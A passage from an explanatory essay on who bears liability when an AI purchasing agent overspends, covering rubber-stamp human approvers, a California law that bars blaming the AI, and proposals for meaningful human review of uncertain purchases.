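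Suppose Bob's company has an employee approve every purchase over 1,000 euros. The employee handles 400 an hour, or one every nine seconds, and sees the price but not Dana's message. When Dana complains, the company can say that a person approved the purchase. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to delegation chains only to absorb liability. Dana could end up in the employee's position if the assistant asks her to approve Bob's agent on a screen that doesn't show a price.

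California's new law may increase the temptation to blame the nearest person, who is often the one who clicked a button. Under the law, a company can't blame the AI, but it can still present evidence that another person was at fault.

A well-designed human approval step would have stopped the 1,900-euro charge, so removing the approvals would be a poor solution. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting routine decisions through and making reviewers put real effort into uncertain ones, for example by requiring them to give a reason. Bob's employee might then see twelve purchases an hour instead of 400, each with the customer's original request next to the price.

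A court or an arbitrator can also ask what the person knew, how much time they had and whether they could have stopped the purchase. The employee with nine seconds and no access to the request had very little control, and the managers who set the pace had a lot. The answers can also count against a user. If Dana had told her assistant that she had to be in Lisbon by Friday whatever it cost, she would have known what she was allowing and could have set a limit, so she would have to pay the 1,600 euros.
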